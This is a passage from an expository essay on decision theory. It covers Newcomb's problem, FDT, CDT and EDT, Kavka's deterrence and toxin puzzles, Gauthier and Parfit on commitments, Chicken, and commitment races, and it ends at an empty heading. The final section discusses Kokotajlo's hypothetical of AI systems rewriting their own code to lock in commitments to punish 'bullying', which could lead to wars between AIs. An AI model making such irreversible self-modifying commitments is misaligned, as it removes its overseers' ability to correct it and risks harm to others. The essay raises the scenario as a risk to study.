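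Their description is narrower than the one used above, because it covers only what the agent does in the present problem. For example, they count it as unfair for a mind reader to give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this mind reader ignores how people decide, so any two algorithms with the same policy still do equally well. Which policy is best depends on how likely the agent is to meet him. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both. If the agent will meet either that predictor or the mind reader, taking both boxes is the better policy when the probability of meeting the mind reader is above about 49.5%.

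People often base their treatment of someone in one situation on what they have learned about her behaviour in another. A lender, for example, may turn a shopkeeper away because of how she treats her suppliers. If we exclude all such cases as unfair, we exclude much of what makes it worthwhile to keep promises or refuse threats.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case that their own definition doesn't handle. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Suppose there are two buttons, and the copy presses the left one. The rule is then "anyone who presses left loses 100", which seems to depend only on what people do. But the FDT agent will press whatever its copy presses, so it always loses, while agents who reason differently may win. It could avoid the loss half the time by tossing a coin, if its copy's coin fell independently, but an agent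 without a coin can't avoid it.

Intuitively, this game is unfair to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing how FDT does in it with how CDT does in a game that punishes people for acting like a copy of a CDT agent. However, they don't know a principled way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another, or whether a match always exists. They also have no formal test for whether a problem is fair. One difficulty is that the rule about the left button may be fair if someone wrote it without thinking of any agent. We have to know where the rule came from to see that it targets FDT, and a list of acts and outcomes doesn't include that information.

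Even a perfect definition of fairness wouldn't remove the need for a prior. Each of the four policies towards blackmailers and drivers in an earlier section was best under some prior, and all of those environments were fair in the broad sense. A theory that does well in every fair problem when the agent knows which one it faces can still do badly if the agent is wrong about which problems it is likely to meet.

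### "Why aren't you rich?"

Newcomb's problem is the main test of whether the richer agent is the more rational one. People who take one box end up far richer on average than those who take both, and everyone knows this in advance. One argument against taking both boxes is that if it were the rational choice, the people who made it would be richer.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards irrational choices, irrational people will be rich. David Lewis took the same view in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). The predictor had set the money aside for irrational people before anyone chose, so people who took both boxes never had a chance to get it.

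Lewis also considered whether defenders of CDT could turn the argument around with a predictor who rewards people for going against EDT, and concluded that they couldn't. Once the predictor has convincingly announced that he rewards people he expects to make a certain choice, making that choice is evidence of a reward, so EDT recommends it. The announcement doesn't change what CDT recommends, because the choice still doesn't cause the reward.

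EDT agents can predictably lose in other ways, as in XOR blackmail, where they pay for a letter that contains good news. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells thinks causal decision theorists have a good answer to the original argument, but he constructs a new problem in which, he claims, a sound version of that argument counts against EDT. He distinguishes doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities.

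Adam Bales made a similar distinction in 2018 with a case about hair colour. Half the people in a group have black hair and half have blonde hair, and each can press a button marked "black" or one marked "blonde". Pressing the button that matches their hair gets black-haired people $1,000,000 and blonde people $100. Anyone who presses the other button gets nothing. If 99% of people with each hair colour press the matching button, those who press "black" get an average of $990,000 and those who press "blonde" get an average of $99. But a blonde person who pressed "black" would get nothing, so the averages don't show which button anyone should press.

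Bales argues that the two groups faced different circumstances. Comparing people's riches tells us about the rationality of their choices only if their circumstances were the same, apart from the choice itself and whatever it makes a difference to. The choice makes no difference to hair colour, so the comparison is unfair if the groups differ in hair colour. Whether it is also unfair if the contents of the opaque box differ depends on what "makes a difference" means. It is unfair if the choice has to cause the contents, but fair if the choice only has to be evidence for them. CDT and EDT disagree about which of these matters, so Bales concludes that the argument can't settle the dispute between them.

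Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden thought they had found a way past this deadlock. In their example, a perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one he expects the agent to take. People who take A get $1,000,000 and people who take C get nothing. But B is at least as good as A whatever he predicted, and sometimes better, so a CDT agent rules out A. It then knows that he didn't predict A, and for similar reasons it rules out B and takes C. When someone takes C, all the crates are empty, so even by causal standards C is no better for them than A or B. Hare and Hedden concluded that the argument from riches now works. Bales replied that C isn't worse than the others by causal standards either, so anyone who calls it irrational must already have rejected those standards.

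Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the disagreement as a dialogue. Erica, who takes one box, holds that riches are evidence of rationality if the same person faces the same choice repeatedly and always chooses the same way. Chloe, who takes both, objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities, but finds it hard to say which comparison would be fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a theory does well in one odd case if it does badly elsewhere. Alphabetical decision theory does badly almost everywhere, and they think EDT fails in the smoking lesion problem. But they say that using this reply alone against a new theory begs the question. Their complaint is fair, although Bales's analysis suggests that their own appeal to how rich agents end up has the same weakness.

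The deadlock matters less to a programmer who decides how an agent will reason before the predictor examines it. Her decision causes the forecast, so both sides can agree that she should choose a procedure that takes one box.

### Sjölander's measure

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that people often claim one theory outperforms another without defining performance. His own definition takes the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to adopt a decision theory, perhaps through education. The measure is

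E(U(d))

where U(d) is the utility that a person would get if the population's decision theory were set to d, and E is the average over the population. It resembles V(D), but it uses the actual distribution of people and circumstances instead of an agent's prior.

Sjölander compares CDT and EDT with a new theory that he calls personal decision theory (PDT). In his version of CDT, people choose the act that would have the best average effect if everyone in the population did it. PDT tells each person to choose the act that they expect to be best for them in particular. He makes two assumptions:

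- **Correct models.** People who follow a theory have correct beliefs about the quantities that the theory tells them to compare.
- **No direct effect.** A person's decision theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

He then proves three theorems. With correct models, people who follow EDT all make the same choice as one another, and so do people who follow CDT. With both assumptions, CDT does at least as well as any theory, such as EDT, that leads everyone to make the same choice. Under the same two assumptions, PDT does at least as well as any theory at all.

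For example, suppose smoking is good for 60% of people and bad for the other 40%. Each person gets 1 for doing what suits them and 0 otherwise. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes, and the average is 0.6. If everyone follows PDT, only the 60% smoke, and the average is 1.

PDT's victory depends heavily on the assumption of correct models. With a correct model, a CDT agent knows the average effect of each act, while a PDT agent knows exactly what each act would bring them personally. As long as only acts matter, anyone who has that personal knowledge and chooses the best act will do at least as well as anyone else. The theorem therefore compares people with different amounts of information as well as different rules. It also doesn't single out an algorithm, because a table that assigned each person the act PDT would choose would do just as well.

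In Newcomb's problem, the assumption of no direct effect can fail. A person's decision theory may influence the prediction, for example through eye movements or brain activity that the predictor observes, and the prediction determines whether the million is in the box, whatever the person goes on to do. PDT's guarantee then does not apply.

Let x be the small sum, z the large sum, and q(d) the probability that the predictor forecasts two boxes when people follow theory d. Sjölander assumes that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box. CDT and PDT recommend both. The averages are

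E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − q(CDT))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − q(EDT))

If Δ is q(CDT) − q(EDT), CDT does better when x is greater than zΔ, or

Δ < x/z

With the usual payoffs of $1,000 and $1,000,000, x/z is 0.001, so CDT does better only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-box forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

A predictor can be very accurate even if Δ is zero. For example, he might look only at age and education, which correlate with people's choices. Teaching everyone a different decision theory wouldn't change their age or education, so the forecasts would stay the same and CDT would do better by $1,000. If he looks at something that the theory affects, and Δ is 0.5, EDT does better by $499,000. EDT agents consider how strongly choices and forecasts correlate, while Sjölander's measure depends on how much the forecasts would change if people changed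 their theory. Neal's advice to take both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns agrees with this measure if the patterns don't depend on people's decision theories.

We can treat blackmail the same way if t₁ from the last section becomes the chance of a threat when a policy-maker makes people pay, and t₀ the chance when the policy-maker makes them refuse. But this applies only where each person faces the blackmailer separately. Sjölander notes that his framework doesn't yet cover repeated decisions or complex interactions between agents, which many threats and promises involve.

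His comparison between theories also has to assume that two theories that lead everyone to the same choice lead to the same forecasts. Under this assumption, all theories that always lead to taking one box tie, and so do all theories that always lead to taking both. Without it, CDT agents might, for example, be harder to predict than PDT agents, and the two groups would then get different results despite making the same choice. The measure could then rank algorithms with the same policy differently, but only because some are easier to predict.

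Choosing at random may do better than always taking one box or always taking both. If the predictor forecasts whichever choice the agent is more likely to make, an agent that takes both boxes 49% of the time will always find the million there, and will average $1,000,490. Sjölander shows more generally that randomising may be best when the forecasts respond gradually to the agent's probabilities.

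### A standard for judging choices and a way of making them

We can judge procedures by V(D), counting the one with the highest V(D) as best, without requiring an agent to calculate V(D) whenever it has to choose. Suppose the shopkeeper finds the best reply 90% of the time when she works it out herself, and her father's card gives the best reply 95% of the time. If mistakes are equally bad either way, she should follow the card, even though she isn't maximising anything when she follows it.

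Moral philosophers draw the same distinction when they discuss consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. People who constantly try to calculate consequences may bring about worse ones than people who follow simple rules. Many consequentialists reply that their view is a standard for what is right, and that it can recommend following rules. In the comments on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, its author makes a similar point about CDT. A CDT agent that commits itself to keeping promises because the commitment has good effects has used CDT to choose a different way of behaving, without giving up CDT.

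Accepting a standard also leaves a lot undecided. The same essay points out that two agents may share a decision theory as an ideal and still differ in how they model a problem, what evidence they notice, and how they approximate calculations too long to do in full. This affects acausal dependence, because two agents that both believe in maximising V(D) may reason differently about the same threat.

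## Is it rational to stick to the best policy when the act it requires only costs you?

An agent can accept that refusing blackmail is its best policy and still wonder whether to refuse once a letter comes. In mechanical blackmail, it will then lose 1,000,000 if it refuses and only 1,000 if it pays. The policy was meant to deter the blackmailer, and it has failed. A hitchhiker who has reached the city may similarly doubt whether to pay the driver, although in that case the promise has already secured the ride.

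The argument for going through with it has two premises:

1. The policy is the best one to have, so it is rational to have it.
2. If it is rational to have a policy, it is rational to do the acts it requires.

If both are true, it is rational to refuse the blackmailer and pay the driver, even though each act only leaves the agent worse off. It is also rational to carry out a threat that has failed, as long as making and carrying out such threats was the best policy to have.

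Whether a policy is best depends on the prior, but philosophers have mostly argued about whether an act is rational because the best policy requires it. Some call the view that it is rational the inheritance principle, because the act is supposed to inherit its rationality from the policy.

### Kavka's two puzzles

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. Bluffing is unlikely to work, because the nation's rival would probably learn the truth through leaks or spies. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation's leaders know they would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

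Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Let an attack kill 100 million people and retaliation kill another 100 million.

| | Chance of attack | Deaths if it comes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation does not intend to retaliate | 50% | 100 million | 50 million |
| Nation intends to retaliate, and would | 1% | 200 million | 2 million |

It is clearly better to have the intention to retaliate, but once the missiles have landed, acting on it would only add 100 million deaths. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. This contradicts the principle that it is wrong to intend what you know to be wrong, which philosophers from Abelard to Sidgwick seem to have taken for granted. Kavka explained that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, whereas this one does good by influencing somebody else, and the act never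 takes place if it succeeds.

He then argued that rational and morally good leaders couldn't form the intention to retaliate. To intend something rationally, a person has to be moved by reasons for doing it, and these leaders have conclusive reasons against retaliating. They have a good reason to want the intention, but that isn't a reason to retaliate, so they could acquire the intention only by becoming less rational or less good.

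Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) has the same structure without the moral stakes. A rich scholar will put $1 million in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes that, at that moment, she sincerely intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day and do no lasting harm. He is very good at judging intentions, and he doesn't care whether she drinks it. She would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But by morning he will have either paid her or not, so drinking the toxin will only make her ill. If she can foresee that she will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to.

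### Gauthier's change of mind

In the 1980s David Gauthier accepted the inheritance principle for both promises and threats. He held that if forming an intention has the highest expected utility, acting on it later is rational, provided the agent still thinks its original judgment was correct given what it knew at the time. On this view the woman should drink the toxin, and the nation should retaliate.

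In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out part of his reasoning: a rational agent can't intend to do something irrational, and it is rational to intend to retaliate, so retaliating must be rational. MacIntosh remarks that this looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were. He allows that the argument may be better than it looks, since rationality may depend on usefulness in a way that truth doesn't. But one can equally well argue in reverse that if retaliating is irrational, a rational agent can't intend to do it.

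In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier kept his view of promises but gave up his view of threats. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The farmer whose crops ripen first will retire to Florida after the harvest, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is a poor liar. Once his own crops are in, he won't return his neighbour's help if he considers only the consequences from then on. The neighbour knows this, so each harvests alone.

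Gauthier argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how someone's life goes, including the effect of the opportunities it creates. A farmer whose deliberation would lead him to return his neighbour's help can sincerely assure the neighbour that he will, and so he gets the help. He would do better still if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it, but he can't choose to do both, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it.

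Under the resulting test, an agent should carry out a commitment if doing so will leave it better off than if it had made no commitment at all, even if some other act would now be better still. The table applies the test to cases from earlier sections and to the toxin.

| Commitment | Result of carrying it out | Result if the agent had never committed itself | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
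| Borrower promised to repay | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Hitchhiker promised to pay | 999,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Woman resolved to drink the toxin | $1 million and a day's illness | Nothing | Yes |
| Threatener said he would do harm | −5 | 0 | No |
| Blackmail victim resolved to refuse | −1,000,000 | −1,000 | No |

The difference comes from what has happened by the time each commitment must be carried out. The borrower has to decide whether to repay only if the lender has already lent her the money, so by then her promise has benefited her. The threatener has to decide whether to do the harm only if the target has refused, so by then his threat has failed. Gauthier says that the threatener, unlike the borrower, has learned that making the commitment was a mistake, however sensible it seemed.

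He tells people who think it mad to drink the toxin that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink". He points out that they would accept an unpleasant arrangement that forced them to drink it, such as spending the night tied to a couch with a tube in their mouth and a time lock on the vial. If that is rational, he thinks, it must be rational to simply decide to drink it and sleep comfortably. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about commitment devices, and one can give the same answer, that someone who isn't bound still has no reason to drink in the morning.

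### What the test gives up

Gauthier admits that his test rules out some useful promises. In one version of the harvest story, the farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour work alone. If he promises to return his neighbour's help and keeps his word whatever happens, he has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0 through bad luck. This is worth 6.4 on average, so making the promise is better than working alone. But in the unlucky case he would have done better without promising, so by Gauthier's test he should not return the help. The only promise he can sincerely make is to return the help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by working alone. The neighbour therefore refuses, and the farmer gets 5.

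Gauthier's solution was to let an agent commit itself to a general policy as well as to single acts. The agent then asks whether carrying out a particular threat will leave it better off than if it had never adopted the policy. Suppose the threatener in the table has already made nine successful threats, each worth 10 to him, and the tenth fails. If he does the harm, he loses 5 and is still 85 ahead, so by this test he should do it. If he would lose 500, he should back down. Similarly, a victim of mechanical blackmail may refuse to pay if its policy has deterred more than 999 other demands that it would have paid.

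Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would ruin the person who made it. He holds that no rational agent can sincerely make such a threat, however unlikely it is to fail and have to be carried out. He also suggests that threats might never be worth making in a world of fully rational people, because people might do best to resist them.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, objects that this protects an agent from an unlikely disaster by exposing it to a likely one. In the nuclear example above, the nation would accept 50 million expected deaths instead of 2 million. He also finds a contradiction in the theory. Suppose the leaders could have themselves brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. They should do so, because otherwise an attack would be much more likely, but the brainwashing would give them an intention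 that the theory forbids.

### The threat-ignorer and the coconut

Derek Parfit rejected the inheritance principle altogether in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. He was responding to Gauthier's earlier work, not to *Assure and Threaten*, but his main example is a problem for both.

Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide their intentions from the other. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb, because he wants to make the other his slave. The victim can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he manages to do this. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut, and the victim knows that he means it. According to the inheritance principle, the victim should refuse and die over a coconut, because it was rational to become someone who ignores threats.

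Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later said that an agent needn't stick to a disposition (a settled tendency to act in some way) after learning that acquiring it made its life go worse. This allows the victim to hand over the coconut. Parfit therefore adds that ignoring threats once saved the victim's life, and that a rescue party has just landed, so the victim will soon be free if he gives in. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better on the whole, because he would have died long ago without it. On Gauthier's revised view, he should still refuse and be killed. The test in *Assure and Threaten* seems to give the same result, if the victim compares refusing now with never having adopted the policy.

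Gauthier could instead have said that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is still good for the agent. The victim could then rationally give up the coconut. But once his neighbour has helped him, the farmer bound for Florida would also be better off without his trustworthiness, so he could rationally break his promise. Parfit concludes that Gauthier would lose his defence of keeping promises if he made this change.

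In another of Parfit's examples, which he calls Schelling's Case, a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it and realises that threats are now useless. Under the drug's influence, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts do no good, since the robber was already convinced. Parfit thinks they are plainly irrational, even though it was rational to take the drug that caused them.

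A defender of the inheritance principle could answer that the robber doesn't care what the man does with his manuscripts, while a blackmailer does care what her target would do with her letter. The policy consists in refusing, whereas burning manuscripts is only a side effect of the drug. This difference is real, but Parfit could reply that the agent's disposition to refuse is what keeps a blackmailer away, and that the refusal itself achieves nothing if she has sent the letter anyway.

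Gauthier also argued that people who accept his view will do better than people who don't. Parfit answers that this could show only that the view is useful to believe. He imagines a demon who rewards everyone who believes that an act is rational only if the person doing it is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. People would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false.

David Lewis took a similar position on nuclear deterrence. Gauthier had claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the acts it requires. Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are two different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. A soldier who has formed the intention in order to protect his country has done right but is also prepared to do something terrible, and Lewis saw no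 need for a single verdict on him. He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually practised it.

Parfit and Lewis have to accept that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally, and that a rational agent who can't do this will sometimes die in the desert. Parfit doesn't count this against his view, because other people can always choose to reward irrationality, and a good theory should recognise that they can.

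### MacIntosh's reversion problem

Mark Vorobej used the inheritance principle against Gauthier. A nation does best to be disposed to retaliate until it is attacked, and then does best to be disposed not to. If acts inherit their rationality from the disposition that is best to have, retaliating is irrational once the nation has been attacked, which is the only time it could retaliate. As MacIntosh reports, Gauthier answered that the nation had already allowed for the chance that deterrence would fail when forming the intention to retaliate, so considering that chance again would count it twice. MacIntosh disagrees, because deterrence was still possible when the nation formed the intention but is no longer possible after the attack.

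MacIntosh applies the same objection to promises and calls it the reversion problem. Once his neighbour has helped, the farmer would do best to intend not to help in return. His desires haven't changed, so he has the same reason to adopt this intention as he had to adopt the old one. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help. MacIntosh concludes that both of Gauthier's theories end up recommending the same acts as ordinary maximising, and that neither makes it rational to keep promises or carry out threats.

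An updateless agent avoids the reversion problem because it never asks which policy would be best from now on. But anyone convinced by the objection will ask why an agent should keep using a prior it knows is out of date.

MacIntosh's own solution is that the agent's desires should change. At first the farmer cares only about his harvest. He sees that he would get help if he cared more about keeping his word than about saving himself some work. Caring about this would serve his present desires, so he comes to do so. When the time comes to return the help, he most wants to return it. He has no reason to change back, because by his new desires that would be a mistake. In the same way, a nation that wants as few deaths as possible would come to want retaliation only in the case where it had threatened to retaliate. Even then, it wouldn't want to retaliate if it found out that no threat could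 have made this enemy less likely to attack.

This account doesn't need the inheritance principle, because the agent never acts against the desires it has at the time. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person's desires would change in this way without drugs or hypnosis, just as beliefs change in response to evidence. This is hard to believe of most people, who can't start to want something just because wanting it would be useful. MacIntosh expects many philosophers to call the change bad faith. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon mentions another possible objection, that a truly rational agent can't have senseless and destructive revenge among its aims. Lewis considered the idea of implanting a desire to retaliate, and answered that if it clashed with the person's other desires, acting on it would be rational only in a minimal sense.

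The change of desires also doesn't make the outcome better by the original standard. If the nation retaliates, 200 million people are dead, which would have horrified its leaders before their desires changed. For someone comparing procedures by V(D) with fixed utilities, changing one's desires is just another commitment device.

A milder form of this is familiar, however. A CDT agent that would be ashamed to cheat the driver already has enough reason to pay her. The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that CDT agents with a vengeful streak would rarely face blackmail either, and that someone who wanted to build a successful agent could give it CDT and a concern for other people.

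### A bomb in plain view

Schwarz made this suggestion in a critique of FDT. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and he called some of the theory's advice insane. The best-known example of such advice comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's case Bomb.

An agent has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. The right box is safe but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left one, she would have put nothing in it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or deter anybody.

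FDT tells the agent to take the left box. If the agent considers death as bad as losing $10 million, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy when there is a bomb in the left box | Expected loss, judged before the prediction |
|---|---|
| Take the right box | $100 |
| Take the left box | $10 million × 10⁻²⁴, or $10⁻¹⁷ |

An agent with the second policy would almost certainly find the left box empty and save $100. This remains the better policy unless death is as bad as losing $10²⁶. But the agent in MacAskill's story can see the bomb, and it knows that it is about to burn to death and that nobody will be better off as a result.

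Defenders of FDT answer that we have to weigh the case by its probability. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left box, all but one find it empty. People accept much larger risks of death to save $100, for example by driving across town to a cheaper shop. Critics reply that there may have been only one agent and one prediction, which was wrong. The defenders have shown that taking the left box is the better policy, and the critics needn't deny this. But the defenders still need the inheritance principle to conclude that the agent should now take it.

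MacAskill's case is possible, though extremely unlikely, because he allowed for the predictor to make mistakes. Some people object that the case is impossible. They would be right if the predictor never made mistakes, because an agent who would take the left box would then never see a bomb in it.

A more useful reply is that nobody should be so confident in a predictor. Suppose that, before looking, the agent thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone has put a bomb in the left box regardless of what the agent would do. The policy of taking the left box then has an expected loss of about $100, the same as taking the right box. If the chance is any higher, the right box is better even for an FDT agent. Most people would surely give a higher chance to a faulty predictor or a false story, so in a realistic version the right box would probably be the better choice under FDT. This makes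 FDT's advice much less dangerous in practice, but it doesn't help with the case as MacAskill described it.

### Reading the theories as theories of commitment

Some people sympathetic to FDT think the two sides are answering different questions. They propose that decision theory is about which act is rational, while FDT and other updateless theories are about what an agent should commit itself to. The agent makes one very general commitment, as early as it can, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound itself to do. It then refuses blackmailers and pays drivers. In MacAskill's case it takes the left box out of loyalty to that commitment, and it can admit that this is a terrible thing to do.

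This view gives up the inheritance principle and comes close to Parfit's and Lewis's. A CDT agent can also accept it, for the same reason it would buy a commitment device. The agent still needs an account of acausal dependence to work out which commitments it would have been good to make, for instance when it deals with someone who reasons similarly but not identically.

The proposal also depends on whether an agent can bind itself just by deciding to. People do this on a small scale when they resolve to get up early and then get up even though they don't want to. Whether an agent could keep such a resolution when it sees a bomb is an empirical question. If Kavka is right, a rational agent can't form such a resolution just by deciding to, because it already knows it would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out.

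The commitment also does not affect forecasts someone made from information that predates it, as in Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case. Supporters of the proposal reply that nobody has been predicting human beings closely enough for this to matter much.

The next table shows what each approach implies, assuming the predictors are accurate enough that refusing blackmail and taking the left box are the best policies.

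| Approach | Pay the driver in the city? | Refuse with the letter in hand? | Take the box with the bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each act by its own consequences | No | No | No |
| Let acts inherit rationality from the best policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out a commitment only if this beats never having made one | Yes | No, unless the policy has saved more than refusing costs | No |
| Make a commitment, or change your desires, before the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |

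Many people would probably want to pay the driver and leave the bomb alone, and only Gauthier's later test supports both choices. To keep this test, they must answer the reversion problem and accept that they can't make the farmer's risky promise, even when the risk is worth taking. They will also pay a mechanical blackmailer who has never troubled them before, and she will send them a letter because she can predict that they will pay.

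## What happens when both sides choose their commitments?

The calculations so far used fixed proportions of responsive and unresponsive threateners, and the agent chose the policy that suited those proportions. But a threatener can choose his policy too, by the same kind of calculation.

### When making threats is the best policy

Take a threatener who can't predict anybody, and so treats all his targets alike. He can bind himself, at no cost, to carry out whatever he threatens. Let y be the share of targets who yield, and L what he loses by doing the harm. He gains the demand c from each target who yields and loses L on each one who refuses. Making threats is better than leaving people alone when

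y × c > (1 − y) × L

which rearranges to y > L / (c + L).

| Case | Demand (c) | Threatener's loss from doing the harm (L) | Threats are worth making if more than this share of targets yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat game in the first section | 10 | 5 | 33.3% |
| Trading agent | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| Mechanical blackmail | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |

The harm to the target, H, doesn't appear in the condition, although a larger H will presumably make more people yield.

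A mechanical blackmailer who threatened people blindly would ruin herself unless practically everyone gave in, so she has to predict who will. Even a mediocre forecast can make threats profitable. If only 20% of the targets in the threat game would yield, a threatener who threatens everyone loses an average of 2 per target. If she instead has a test that tells payers from refusers correctly 90% of the time, and threatens only the people it identifies as payers, then out of 100 people she threatens 18 who pay and 8 who refuse, and ends up 140 ahead. Refusers still do better than payers, losing an average of 5 rather than 9. If fewer than about 5% of people would yield, even these selective threats lose money.

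People who refuse to give in to threats therefore protect people who would give in. But once the threats have stopped, being willing to give in has no disadvantage. If enough people gradually return to being willing, making threats becomes worthwhile again.

An updateless agent's best policy may be to refuse others' threats while making its own, if its prior assigns enough probability to targets who would yield. V(D) includes the victims' losses only if the agent cares about them. Otherwise, only the risk of retaliation or a bad reputation would deter it.

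Each side's best policy now depends on the other's. The next table uses the threat game's payoffs and assumes that each side can recognise the other's policy.

| | Target refuses everyone | Target pays only those who would threaten it regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener threatens regardless | Threatener −5, target −50 | Threatener +10, target −10 |
| Threatener threatens only those he expects to pay him | 0 each | 0 each |

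If the target has already settled on refusing everyone, the threatener does better by being responsive and leaving it alone. If the threatener has already settled on threatening regardless, the target does better by paying. Each would therefore like to settle its own policy and have the other adapt to it.

### Chicken

Game theorists study this kind of conflict with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. These are one driver's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

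| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

Before they set off, each driver can bind herself to go straight by visibly throwing away her steering wheel, or she can keep it and respond to what the other has done. A driver who responds will swerve if the other has no wheel. If both have kept their wheels, suppose that both swerve. Let p be the probability that the other driver binds herself. Then the two options are worth

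Bind: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 4p

Respond: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Binding is better when p is less than 1/2. If each driver thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will bind herself, binding is worth 2.8 to her and responding is worth 2.4, so both throw away their wheels and crash. Each calculated correctly, and 30% may even have been a reasonable estimate for drivers in general.

In a large population of drivers with accurate beliefs, half would bind themselves, because at that point neither option is better. A quarter of all meetings would end in a crash, and drivers would average 2 instead of the 3 they would get if everyone responded.

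A worse crash makes drivers safer only if their beliefs about p are very accurate. If a crash leaves each driver with −98 instead of 0, binding is better only when p is less than 1/100. Drivers with accurate beliefs would then crash in 1 meeting out of 10,000 and average 2.98. But a driver who thinks p is 0.5% will still throw away her wheel, even if the true figure is 5%.

Throwing away a wheel also achieves nothing if the other driver isn't looking. A driver can protect herself from this tactic by wearing a blindfold, but then she has to guess what the other will do. Going straight is again better if she thinks the other is less than 50% likely to go straight, so two drivers in blindfolds can crash for the same reason as before.

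### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that consequentialists will want to make commitments as soon as possible, and that the results can be disastrous. He uses "consequentialists" more narrowly than moral philosophers do, to mean agents who choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about, for example through somebody's earlier malice. He describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reputation at stake. Giving in rewards whoever commits first, so these agents have a reason to commit early.

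If Alice predicts Bob's commitment and adapts to it, Bob is first in this sense, even if he makes it a year later. An agent can therefore be first by committing before it thinks about the other party at all. An agent that thinks for longer may discover a commitment that it then has to accommodate. Agents would do better as a group if they all learned more about one another before committing, but each can gain by committing earlier, when it knows less.

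Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, all based on the agent's prior at that moment. If the agent then expects most others to adapt to its demands, its policy will be to make demands. If it expects that some others have already bound themselves, its policy may be to give in to them.

A real agent also can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs, including what other agents' programs will do, so it has to decide how long to think before it commits to a policy. It may commit to something foolish if it stops too early, but others could commit first while it is still thinking. Bluffing doesn't help against agents that can follow its reasoning.

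Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. They have different ideas of what bullying is, and when they meet years later, they go to war. Two different but respectable definitions of a fair bargain are enough to cause such a conflict. Suppose that A and B can each gain up to 100 from a deal. A can gain up to 50 without reducing B's gain, but each additional unit for A reduces B's gain by two.

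| Definition of a fair deal | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining solution: make the product of the two gains as large as possible | 50 | 100 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: give both the same fraction of the most they could have gained | 66.7 | 66.7 |

If A counts any offer below 66.7 as bullying, and B any offer below 100, no deal will satisfy them both. Neither is trying to exploit the other, and both would be better off with either deal than with a war.

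Kokotajlo argues that such wars could happen between AI systems even though people seldom bind themselves to anything so destructive. A person can't easily make a lifelong commitment, but an AI system might do so by altering its code, and others might find its commitment easier to believe. Some AI systems may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and says this would have gone very badly if she had been able to bind herself. He doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome, only that the stakes are high enough to justify much more thought.

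### Would capable agents avoid the race?

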